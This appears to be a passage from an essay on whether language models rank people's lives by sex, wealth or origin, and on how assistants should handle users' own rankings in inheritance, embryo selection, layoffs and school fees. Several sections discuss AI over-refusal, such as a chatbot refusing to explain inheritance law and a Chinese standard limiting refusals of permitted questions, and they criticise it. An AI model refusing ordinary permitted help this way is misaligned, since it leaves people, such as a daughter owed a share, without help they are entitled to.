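| Highly ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urging the model to make an effort against not doing so | 76.8% |
| Calling the model "world-class" against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is no different from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear benefit. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 people led to no better work than a prompt with nothing at stake. The other rows show that the models could vary the quality of their work and that the judges could detect the difference. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the fitted utilities are not desires that motivate the models the way similar preferences would motivate an animal or a person.

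Their experiment is good evidence against the idea that a model is secretly working to save Japanese people at the expense of Americans, but it is less reassuring about triage. A system that allocates ventilators can favour some patients without wanting anything, because its only job is to choose between them. If it picks the boy whenever a boy and a girl have equal chances, the girl dies whether or not the system would write a better essay to help the boy. The four writing tasks also gave the models no way to favour one group over another.

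Zhou and Ackerman describe a study by Slama and colleagues (2026), which found that models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed effects or none on how well they performed tasks. A model may therefore steer a donor's money towards the groups it ranks highly, even if it doesn't work harder for them. It could also influence a parent's spending on school fees in the same way.

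### Stable values, artefacts or habits?

There are at least three ways to interpret these findings. The models may have stable values, which their choices reveal. The preferences may be artefacts of forced choice, as some in the human surveys were. Or the models' dispositions may depend on context, so that each task, language or prompt brings out a different but fairly regular pattern.

Mazeika and colleagues argue that language models have stable values, and the broad rankings support this. Models reliably prefer saving lives to receiving money in every task and language tested so far. The evidence that they have stable preferences about whose life counts for more is much weaker. The preference for the poor comes closest, since it was strong on average and persisted when GPT-5.2 used reasoning. But its size varied too much to call it very stable, as it tripled one person's weight in one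 setting and not in another.

The slight preference for women looks like an artefact of forced choice, because having to break ties would be enough to produce it. Forced choice explains the results for wealth less easily, because those models could have chosen by the number of lives and often didn't. It also cannot explain why a school essay and a news article gave different results, since both used the same two options.

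The idea that models' dispositions depend on context fits the most evidence, but it is also the easiest to defend, because almost any change between contexts is compatible with it. It is useful only if someone can predict which contexts will favour which groups. Trhlik and colleagues found some regularities of that kind, such as the shift towards poorer countries in video scripts. They also point out that a model may be predicting what readers of a Reddit post or an essay expect, without any change in its preferences.

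Three experiments would help to separate the interpretations:

| Change to the test | If values are stable | If forced choice creates the preference | If it depends on context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer "treat them equally" as an answer | The model still favours one group | It nearly always chooses equality | It chooses equality in some tasks only |
| Make the less favoured group larger | The choice flips near the fitted exchange rate | It flips as soon as one group is larger | The flipping point moves with the task |
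| Have the model advise a donor or write triage software | The same group gains each time | Neither group gains | Different groups gain in different jobs |

The equal option matters most for sex because it changed people's answers so much in Bigman and Gray's surveys. But a model might choose it only because developers trained it to sound fair, so the other two experiments would still be necessary.

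Researchers could also check whether exchange rates are consistent with each other. If five American lives equal one Japanese life, and two Japanese lives equal one Pakistani life, then ten American lives should equal one Pakistani life. They could also ask the model for the rate directly and compare its answer with the rate fitted to its choices. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, ran similar checks on prices. They asked six models what a user with certain tastes would pay for various flights, apartments and hotel rooms, and then what price change would make the user indifferent between two of them. If one room is worth $200 to the user and another $150, the price change should reflect that $50 difference. The two kinds of answer disagreed widely and persistently, so no single set of values could reproduce both. Models may treat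 lives differently from prices, but this result is a reason to distrust any exchange rate measured in only one way.

A hospital can test its own system without waiting for researchers to settle the matter. With the design that Blandfort and colleagues used, comparing factory workers with financial brokers, or sons with daughters, takes about 800 short questions. The hospital would have to ask them inside the prompt that its system actually uses, including any instructions and past cases, because the system may answer differently in a blank chat window.

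## What should an assistant do when a user ranks people differently?

A hospital that tests its system can find out whether the system ranks people. Often, though, the user is the one with the ranking. A father may tell a chatbot that his son matters more and ask for help on that basis, or a manager may want a list of redundancies that spares high-status staff. An assistant could do four different things with such a ranking:

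- describe it, by explaining who holds it and why
- apply it, by working out what follows from it at the user's request
- endorse it, by agreeing that it is right
- act on it, by using it to decide what happens to somebody else

People often describe and apply rules they reject. A tax adviser may vote against a tax and still calculate what her client owes. Acting on a ranking also doesn't require endorsing it. A triage program can put boys first without having any opinions about them.

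### Explaining why families prefer sons

Suppose a user asks why families in her district want sons. She might be a student, a nurse or a daughter who has just learned that her parents wanted a boy. A good answer would cover support in old age, continuing the family line, dowry and pressure from relatives. Refusing to answer would protect no one, and a health worker who wants to reduce the preference for sons has to understand it first.

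An assistant's wording can turn a description into an endorsement. If it writes "Sons are worth more because they look after their parents", it accepts the families' reasoning. It can avoid this by writing "many parents expect sons to look after them", which describes a belief that turned out to be wrong for many South Koreans. The assistant should also include dates, because a description of Korean attitudes from 1992 would mislead someone today.

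Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, has a useful comparison. Claude can explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works, because context makes clear that it is answering within the practice. Anthropic asks for more care where such answers could cause harm. If the user next asks which of her children should see a doctor, the assistant should do more than explain the families' reasoning.

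### Dividing an estate

Suppose a woman in Cairo asks how to divide her late father's savings. Egypt applies Islamic inheritance law to Muslims, and under a verse of the Qur'an (4:11) a son takes twice a daughter's share. The family first pays any debts, funeral costs and valid bequests. Some relatives then take fixed fractions, such as one-eighth for the widow of a man with children, and the sons and daughters divide the rest two to one. If $120,000 is left after the initial payments, classical Sunni law divides it like this:

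| Surviving relatives | Division |
|---|---|
| Widow, two sons, one daughter | Widow $15,000, each son $42,000, daughter $21,000 |
| Widow, one daughter, the dead man's brother | Widow $15,000, daughter $60,000, brother $45,000 |
| Father, mother, one son | Father $20,000, mother $20,000, son $80,000 |

Women sometimes inherit as much as men. In the last row, the dead man's mother and father receive the same amount, and half-brothers and half-sisters who share only a mother also inherit equally. But an only daughter can do worse than the two-to-one rule suggests. In the middle row, a son in her place would have taken $105,000 and left his uncle nothing. Shia law gives the uncle's part to the daughter, and mostly Sunni Tunisia has done the same since 1959.

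Defenders of the two-to-one rule usually point to men's duties. In classical law a husband must support his wife and children, while a wife may keep her own money. This is an instrumental reason, so we can test it as we tested the father with a pension. The son still receives twice the daughter's share even if she supports her mother and he supports nobody. Scholars at Al-Azhar, the leading Sunni institution in Cairo, reply that the verse is explicit, so changed circumstances cannot alter the rule.

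Some Muslim reformers read the same text differently. The Tunisian reformer Tahar Haddad argued in 1930 that Islam had improved women's position in stages and that the half share was not meant to be final. The Syrian writer Muhammad Shahrour treated the shares as limits, with the daughter's as a minimum that legislators could raise. Turkey has given sons and daughters equal shares since 1926. Tunisia's president proposed equal shares in 2018, with the right to opt for the traditional division, but parliament never passed the bill. In December 2024 Morocco's council of religious scholars refused to abolish the rule that favours the uncle in the table, but accepted that parents could give property to their daughters while still alive.

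The assistant should do the calculation. A court would reach the same figures, and the answer may help the daughter, because many families press women to give up even the share the law gives them. In 2011 Pakistan made it a crime to cheat a woman out of her inheritance. A daughter who knows she is owed $21,000 is harder to cheat than one whose chatbot refused to discuss the law because it is unequal. The assistant could briefly add that adult heirs can usually agree on a different split.

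An assistant also has to find out which law applies, and it may not be able to tell from the user's religion. In *Molla Sali v. Greece* (2018), a Muslim man left everything to his wife in an ordinary Greek will. His sisters challenged it, and the Greek courts applied Islamic law because he had belonged to the country's Muslim minority. The European Court of Human Rights ruled that this discriminated against the widow. An assistant that assumed every Muslim user wanted Islamic shares would make a similar mistake.

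### Choosing an embryo's sex

A couple in fertility treatment has two healthy embryos, one male and one female, and asks which to transfer. Britain, Canada and India forbid choosing an embryo by sex except for medical reasons, while many American clinics offer it. The assistant can explain the law, how reliable the test is and how likely a transfer is to fail.

If the couple live where the choice is legal and have already decided on a boy, an assistant that helps them find a clinic is acting on their preference. That is easier to defend than recommending a boy to an undecided couple on the grounds that sons are better, which endorses a ranking. The arguments for parental choice discussed earlier apply to the parents' preference, not the assistant's.

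A chatbot also gives its advice to many couples. Anthropic suggests that an assistant imagine 1,000 people sending the same message and choose the best response to them all, because its responses work more like policies than individual choices. If 10,000 undecided couples followed advice to choose a boy, about 4,900 fewer girls would be born than by chance. So the assistant has a reason not to recommend either sex, and even someone who thinks each couple may choose as they like can accept it.

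### Layoffs and rescues

A manager who has to dismiss ten of fifty employees asks an assistant which ones to choose, and adds that the men should stay because they have families to feed. Many people would agree with him. The World Values Survey interviews people in dozens of countries, and in some of them most people say that men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce.

Unlike the estate request, this one asks the assistant to decide who loses. The women are not in the conversation and cannot object, and no law has already fixed the result. Choosing people by sex would be illegal in most countries. The assistant should refuse to use sex as a criterion but can still help with the list, for example by comparing skills, length of service and the work that remains.

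Rankings by occupation are harder to judge. A bank that is closing its printing works has an ordinary reason to dismiss its printers and keep its brokers, since it no longer has anything to print. If the manager instead wants to keep the brokers because they are "a better class of person", the decision is based on esteem, even if the same people would lose their jobs. An assistant that cannot tell which reason the manager has should ask.

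The closure of the printing works is irrelevant in a rescue. A dispatcher who asks the assistant to put the highest-status callers first wants it to give those callers' lives more weight. The assistant should refuse to rank callers by status but keep dispatching.

### Six ways to answer one question

The right answer is less clear when a parent who can afford only one child's school fees asks whether to pay the son's or the daughter's. The parent will decide, but the answer may change the life of a child who is not in the conversation. Designers could have the assistant respond in at least six ways:

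| Design | What the parent gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | No advice | The parent falls back on whatever ranking they had |
| Report the range of views | Arguments for each child | Somebody has to decide which views to include |
| Adapt to the user's culture | The answer the assistant thinks is customary | It may guess wrongly, and the custom may harm the girl |
| Match the population's spread of views | Each answer as often as people give it | The advice depends on a random draw |
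| State a position | A judgement, such as "sex is no reason to choose" | The developer's values reach millions of families |
| Hand the choice to a person | A referral, perhaps to a teacher | That person may share the bias, or not exist |

If an assistant refuses to answer, a parent is likely to do what they would have done anyway, so refusal is not as neutral as it looks. OpenAI has rejected refusal as a general policy. Its rules describe refusing to discuss a topic as "itself a form of agenda", according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*.

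Three of the other designs are forms of pluralistic alignment, which means designing an AI system to represent or serve several value systems instead of one. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) distinguished them in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*. An Overton pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers together. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions a society accepts in public debate. A steerable model adopts whichever perspective someone specifies. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a given population does, so if 70% of parents would choose the daughter, it would say "the daughter" in 70% of conversations.

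These approaches suit different jobs. A researcher who wants to try out a questionnaire before interviewing real people needs the spread of answers, but that spread is useless to a parent who wants a reason. Steering works well when users say what they want, such as the view of a particular school of Islamic law, but badly when the assistant infers their values from a name or a language, because people dissent from their own cultures (see the section on local values). For example, a mother writing in Punjabi may want arguments to use against her in-laws.

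Reporting the range of reasonable views is more useful to the parent, but the designers have to decide which views count as reasonable. If they include "girls matter less", the assistant presents it to the parent as a respectable option, and if they leave it out, they have taken a side in the disagreement. Sorensen and colleagues do not settle which answers are reasonable, and it is hard to see how a definition could do so without moral judgements.

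Later work has looked at how well models do this. Sorensen and colleagues had found evidence that tuning a model into an assistant makes its answers match human populations less closely. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argued that a tuned model often covers in one long reply what the untuned model would have spread over several, so part of the variety moves inside the answers. For *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2025) asked about 1,200 Americans how well models' answers represented their views. Average scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41, where 1 would mean that an answer represented every viewpoint they found, so even the models that seem balanced leave out many people's views.

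*Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that can provide all three forms. A general model works with several smaller ones, each trained on the writing of one community. The general model can summarise all their outputs, pick the one that fits the user, or combine their probabilities. Developers can add a community by training one more small model. However, they still decide which communities get one, and a community's writing may come mostly from its men.

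For the school fees, a mixture of designs seems better than any single one. The assistant could say briefly that sex is not a good reason to choose one child over the other, then ask what each child wants, how many years of school each has left, and whether either could get a scholarship. Many parents would probably find this more useful than a survey of opinions, and it may reveal a way to educate both. Referring the decision to a person makes more sense in a layoff or a rescue, where someone must answer for the result.

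### Do culturally broader models violate more rights?

An assistant that adapts to more cultures could also repeat more of their prejudices. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) looked for this trade-off in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* "WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. They had five language models answer the World Values Survey many times and compared the answers with those of people in 66 countries. Answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 leaned most clearly towards those of WEIRD countries, and answers from BLOOM and Qwen leaned least.

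Three language models then judged whether each answer violated any article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or of three regional charters. An answer counted as a violation if at least two of them judged it to be one. The researchers checked 150 answers by hand and found that the judges were right on 91% of them. The table gives the percentage of each model's answers that counted as violations.

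| Model | Universal Declaration | Southeast Asian declaration | Arab charter | African charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 13.9 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 15.3 |
| Llama-3 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Qwen | 14.0 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 15.6 |
| BLOOM | 15.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 15.2 |

Zhou and colleagues report that BLOOM and Qwen were 2% to 4% more likely to violate human rights. This is true only in comparison with GPT-4, and the differences are percentage points (3.7 for BLOOM and 2.1 for Qwen). Qwen's violation rate was almost the same as that of GPT-3.5, which leaned West about as much as GPT-4 did. BLOOM had fewer violations than GPT-3.5 under all three regional charters. Llama-3 leaned West more than BLOOM or Qwen but had the highest violation rates under the Arab and African charters. GPT-4 did best throughout, but it was also the most capable model, and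 we can't tell from five models whether its capability or its cultural leanings explain the result.

The method also confuses describing with endorsing. When GPT-4 and BLOOM answered that elections "fairly often" exclude opposition candidates, the judges counted this as a violation of political rights, although the question was about what happens, not what should happen. Other answers are more worrying. GPT-3.5 and Qwen agreed that men should be the ones to provide for the family, which is the usual justification for a son's double share. GPT-3.5 and BLOOM agreed that a man should always know where his wife or girlfriend is.

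People's answers are better evidence of a trade-off between cultural fit and women's rights than the answers of the five models, which barely show it. In New Zealand, 91% of people said it is never justified for a man to beat his wife, compared with 23% in Tajikistan. A model that perfectly matched Tajik opinion would say "never" less than a quarter of the time. So a company that adapts its assistant to local opinion will sometimes have to choose between cultural fit and women's rights. Zhou and colleagues suggest writing human rights into a model's principles, but expect this to help only partly.

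### What developers' own rules require

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them. OpenAI's system-level rules come next, followed by instructions from businesses that build on its models, users' requests, and finally guidelines, which context is enough to override. OpenAI prohibits using its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion", which plausibly covers triage software that puts girls last. It wants its assistant, by default, to be objective and not to steer users in pursuit of an agenda.

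When OpenAI adapts ChatGPT to a particular place, it may override only guidelines, unless the law requires more. It could not drop a higher rule about fairness in one country just because many users there favour sons, though a local law might force it to. OpenAI encourages businesses that build on its models to follow the same approach but does not require it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an update to these rules on 18 August 2026, mainly about teenagers, questions with false premises and the assistant's own limits.

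Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement than on ranked rules. By default, Claude keeps its opinions on contested political topics such as abortion to itself, but it may not give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy. This suggests that Claude should set out the debate over inheritance reform without taking a side, and tell a daughter plainly what she is owed. The constitution lists "equal and fair treatment of all individuals" among the values Claude should weigh, along with people's autonomy and the protection of vulnerable groups, in no particular order. Equal treatment is not one of the hard constraints, the few things Claude must never do, such as helping to make biological weapons.

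Anthropic's most specific rule on discrimination is that Claude should never help a business discriminate illegally against users on the basis of protected characteristics, even if the business instructs it to. The daughter in the school-fees question is not a user, so she depends on a more general instruction to avoid harming third parties. Anthropic compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but follows the safety codes that protect other people. University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* describes a published criticism that it is unclear where Anthropic's more specific guidelines come from and how they rank against one another.

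When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, it put conditions on users instead of publishing principles for the assistant. The licence prohibited fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights and any use that discriminates, intentionally or not, on the basis of legally protected characteristics. These conditions cover third parties such as the manager's employees. But DeepSeek released its next major model, R1, under a standard open-source licence with no such conditions. A company can also hardly monitor what people do with a model on their own computers.

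Anthropic's and DeepSeek's rules both refer to protected characteristics. Like the law, they therefore give more protection to a woman whose manager wants to dismiss her because of her sex than to someone the manager looks down on for being a printer.

### Government rules on neutrality

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told federal agencies how to carry it out. Agencies may buy only language models that are truthful about facts and ideologically neutral. Neutrality means that developers may not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and they can end a contract if a vendor refuses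 to correct a violation. In May the Department of Energy (2026) issued instructions to apply the two principles to its own purchases.

These rules apply only to what the government buys, exempt national security systems, and expire in December 2027 unless the budget office extends them. They can still affect ordinary people, because agencies use language models to help deliver benefits and services, as Lawfare points out.

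It is unclear whether "a daughter counts as much as a son" is an ideological judgement. The executive order gives "diversity, equity and inclusion" as an example of an ideological dogma, although Vought omits this example when stating the principle. A developer could probably avoid the problem by stating the equal-treatment rule openly, since the order permits judgements that users can see. An agency that wants its benefits system to treat men and women alike could put this in its own instructions, and discrimination law would often require it to. The ban covers only judgements that developers build in intentionally, so it would not directly cover a model that had learned a preference from its training data.

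China's rules for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values", so they don't aim at neutrality. Providers must also take measures to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, belief, region, sex, age, occupation and health, among other things, when they choose data, train models and provide services. The rules therefore protect the factory worker more explicitly than most Western laws do. But they apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so software that a factory uses only internally to choose whom to dismiss could fall outside them.

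China also limits refusals. Under a national standard that took effect in November 2025, a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions but no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. The permitted set has to include questions about sex, age and occupation, so a chatbot that avoided every question about sons and daughters could fail the test.

### Imposing values and helping with wrongs

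People who object when an assistant rejects a user's ranking often accuse its developer of imposing its morals. They say a company in California has no business telling a family in Cairo how to value its children, and that its assistant talks to so many families that it could change a culture uninvited. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's hope for AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape". Publishing the rules helps the family understand them but doesn't give it a vote on them.

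The usual reply is that an assistant doesn't force a father to do anything by disagreeing with him. This is convincing if the assistant calculates his estate correctly, doesn't lecture him, and waits until he asks, or until a child may be harmed, to say that daughters matter equally. Anthropic also warns against moralising when nobody has asked for ethical guidance. The reply is weaker if the assistant refuses to explain a law that governs his family, because it is then trying to make him behave better by withholding something he needs.

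The father might ask directly whether a son is worth more than a daughter. The question is about moral worth, so the assistant would do better to answer "no", give a reason and acknowledge that some people disagree. A developer that avoids all contested questions would have it list both views instead. The father is free to reject a "no", but a neutral list could suggest to a daughter who asks the same question that her equality is a matter of taste. But the assistant has good reason to report the debate over whether Islamic law should give her an equal share of an estate, because people who agree about her worth disagree about men's duties and how to read the Qur'an.

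The opposite charge is complicity, which means sharing responsibility for a wrong by helping someone else commit it. The philosophers Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin argued in 2013 that complicity comes in degrees, depending on such things as how much the helper contributed, what they knew and whether they shared the wrongdoer's purpose. By these standards, calculating a lawful inheritance involves little or no complicity, even for someone who thinks the law unjust. Writing the manager's list involves much more, because the assistant knows why the women are on it and the list largely determines who goes.

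A defender of the manager's assistant could point out that refusing often achieves nothing with a single manager, because he would otherwise write the list himself. But a manager who needs a clerk to draw up the list has to explain it to someone who might object, and some managers will then drop the idea or find a better reason. With an assistant that never refuses, managers don't have to persuade anyone. Anthropic makes a similar argument about illegitimate seizures of power, which have usually required many people's cooperation and have sometimes failed because enough of them refused.
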